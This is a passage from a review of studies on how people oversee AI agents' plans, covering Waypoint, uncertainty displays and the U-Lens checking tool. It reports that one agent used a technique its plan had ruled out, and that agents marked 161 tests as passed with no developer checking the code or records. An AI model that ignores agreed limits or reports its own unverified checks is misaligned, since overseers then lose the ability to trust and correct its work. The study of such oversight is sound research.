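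Both failures with Waypoint were in the software itself. In one, the agent built the server side of a restore function but left out the button users needed. In the other, it used a technique the plan had explicitly ruled out. Waypoint therefore seems to have made agents more likely to do the checking they had promised, but there is little sign that it made them better at building what the developers had asked for.

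The improvement may not come from better review, either. Waypoint also instructs the agent to work through the tests as it writes the code and attach evidence for each one. An ordinary plan with the same instructions might have done as well. Felder and colleagues compared two complete ways of working, so they cannot tell which part made the difference. They report the figures without a significance test because the two sets of requests differed in size and kind.

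The evidence that agents attached still needs checking. The agents marked 161 tests as passed and left 49 that required human judgement. No developer in the study looked at the code or the records.

### Was the greater readiness to approve earned?

Developers were more willing to approve Waypoint plans, although they did no better on the quiz about the code and the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that a person can delegate well without understanding all the code. They use the term *justified delegation* for approving a particular proposal because of its stated terms and evidence, rather than out of general trust in the agent.

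The results partly support this. Agents carried out a larger share of the requests in Waypoint plans, so people had more reason to expect their changes to survive. But they gave their ratings before the agent wrote any code, so they could see that the plan contained tests but not whether the agent would run them.

The plan ratings are a reason for doubt. Developers became more ready to proceed with Waypoint plans and found them more complete and satisfying, but not significantly more correct. Agents also passed all the tests for the requested features in both modes, so on that measure the ordinary plans deserved just as much confidence.

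The extra readiness therefore seems partly justified for plans that turned out well, but it could be just as high for a bad plan with the same labels and lists. A study could test this by giving developers two Waypoint plans, one of them based on a false assumption.

### Showing where the model is unsure

Waypoint labels the evidence behind an assumption. A system can also show how uncertain the model is about its whole answer or parts of it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how much detail such a display should give.

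In one study, 192 people saw an AI's answers to eight difficult medical questions, half of which were wrong. Participants then answered each question yes or no themselves, and could follow the AI's links or search the web first. They were split into four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty scores, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw red shading that was darker on words with higher uncertainty.

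| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% | 4.16 |

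None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, but apparently didn't help them tell when it was right. Agreement was higher than in the group that saw no scores, both when the AI was right (about 89% versus 83%) and when it was wrong (about 57% versus 52%). Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

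People who saw a score for each step checked outside sources less, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. These participants were about as accurate as the others, so the checks they skipped may have been of little use on such hard questions, though skipping them would be worrying if a link or a search could have revealed the error. They also aimed their searches better, looking things up for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Their lower confidence in their own answers may have been an improvement too, since people who saw no scores were highly confident but wrong about a third of the time.

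The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from the probabilities the model assigned to each word as it wrote, while the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was. One display was a bar, one a diagram and one a set of coloured words. The researchers argue that real tools would also differ in these ways, but the experiment can't show that detail alone caused the differences in results. The researchers also did not correct the scores for overconfidence, which is common in language models.

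Even an accurate score would not reveal every error in a plan. The Lisbon agent copied "11 March" from the request, so it would probably have assigned those words a very high probability. The score would reflect uncertainty about which words to write, not about when the traveller needed to arrive. A score for the assumption that the workshop starts after noon would be more useful, but only if the agent had written that assumption down.

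### Five checks to spend

Few people will check everything in a long plan, so a tool could help them decide what to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 regular users of language models aged 18 to 26. Participants had to prepare an AI-written text, such as a biography or an account of a historical event, for a teammate. The text contained factual errors, and participants could check only five items, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

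Each person did this twice, with different texts. In one version, every sentence had a label rating its estimated support as low, medium or high. The other version, U-Lens, marked specific phrases or relationships between facts and listed them in order of priority. A sentence about someone's legal career, for example, might contain separate claims about the city, the firm and the number of jobs. When the user selected a marking, U-Lens showed what might be wrong and how to check it. The sentence labels and most of the U-Lens markings were based on the same estimates.

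| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens was very good at pointing people to errors, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked. People can look in the right place and still reach the wrong conclusion, like the pilots who opened the correct page but missed the error on it.

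People also used their own judgement about how to check. They followed the tool's main suggestion in 43 of 90 cases.

Mei and colleagues did not measure how many errors people left in the text. One participant said that if an error was in a sentence U-Lens had not marked, there was "no way I would verify that sentence". Six worried that jumping between marked items gave them a fragmented view of the text. Another participant sometimes spent extra time checking the unmarked parts for problems the tool had missed, so it saved less effort than it was supposed to.

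The result might be weaker for plans. The researchers chose texts with a moderate number of errors, so a good ranking could direct all five checks to real errors. If a plan has only one error, at least four of the five checks will find nothing wrong, however good the ranking is. Those checks may still be useful, for example to confirm that a payment will go to the right account.

U-Lens also ranks most items only by how likely they are to be wrong. If *P* is the estimated probability that a statement is supported, its priority is

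*S* = 1 − *P*

This makes sense for facts that matter about equally, but the errors in a plan can have very different consequences. A tool could instead apply the earlier cost-benefit rule and divide the loss that each check is expected to prevent by the time it takes. The numbers here are invented, with money converted into minutes:

| Check on the Lisbon plan | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Loss | Time to check | Minutes saved per minute of checking |
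|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the cheapest trip? | 40% | 50% | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.15 |
| Is the hotel within two kilometres? | 20% | 100% | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 6 |
| Does the flight land before the workshop opens? | 10% | 100% | 180 minutes | 1 minute | 18 |

Ranking these checks by chance of error alone would put them in the wrong order. The traveller would spend 20 minutes repeating the search for cheap flights and might never get to the workshop programme. To rank them better, a tool would need information about what the user stands to lose, which the user would often have to supply.

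### What each change improves

The studies measured different things, so their results do not produce a single ranking of the tools:

| Change | Detecting errors | Effort | Perceived control | Fidelity of execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about assumptions | Less over-reliance than with what-if questions, but no significant difference from the control | No significant change in overall workload | No comparison reported | Not tested |
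| Requiring a written justification | Better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones | Extra writing | No result reported | Not tested |
| Waypoint | Not tested with known errors | About ten more minutes, with similar workload ratings | Higher | More requests carried out, mainly for tests and checks |
| Uncertainty scores | No significant gain in accuracy | Fewer outside checks when each step had a score | Not tested | Not tested |
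| U-Lens | Far fewer checks on correct items, but no significant gain in correct judgements | Less time and lower workload | Some users felt less autonomous | Not tested |

Waypoint has the best evidence for improving perceived control and fidelity, and U-Lens has the best evidence for saving effort. Written justification has the clearest evidence for helping people detect errors, although that evidence comes from suggestions about academic writing rather than plans. Designers can also change what happens before or after the plan appears. In the spreadsheet study, clarifying questions drew out requirements early. Judging example cases helped people choose the right rule, and an automated reviewer stopped most of the dangerous commands that people had approved.

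Adding several of these changes to the same review step could make it worse. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that their combined version may have divided people's attention among too many things. If the Lisbon traveller has five minutes and the tool fills them with questions, coloured words and a list of assumptions, no time is left to open the workshop programme. A one-line note that the agent has not checked when the workshop starts would take a few seconds to read, and the traveller would know what to look up.
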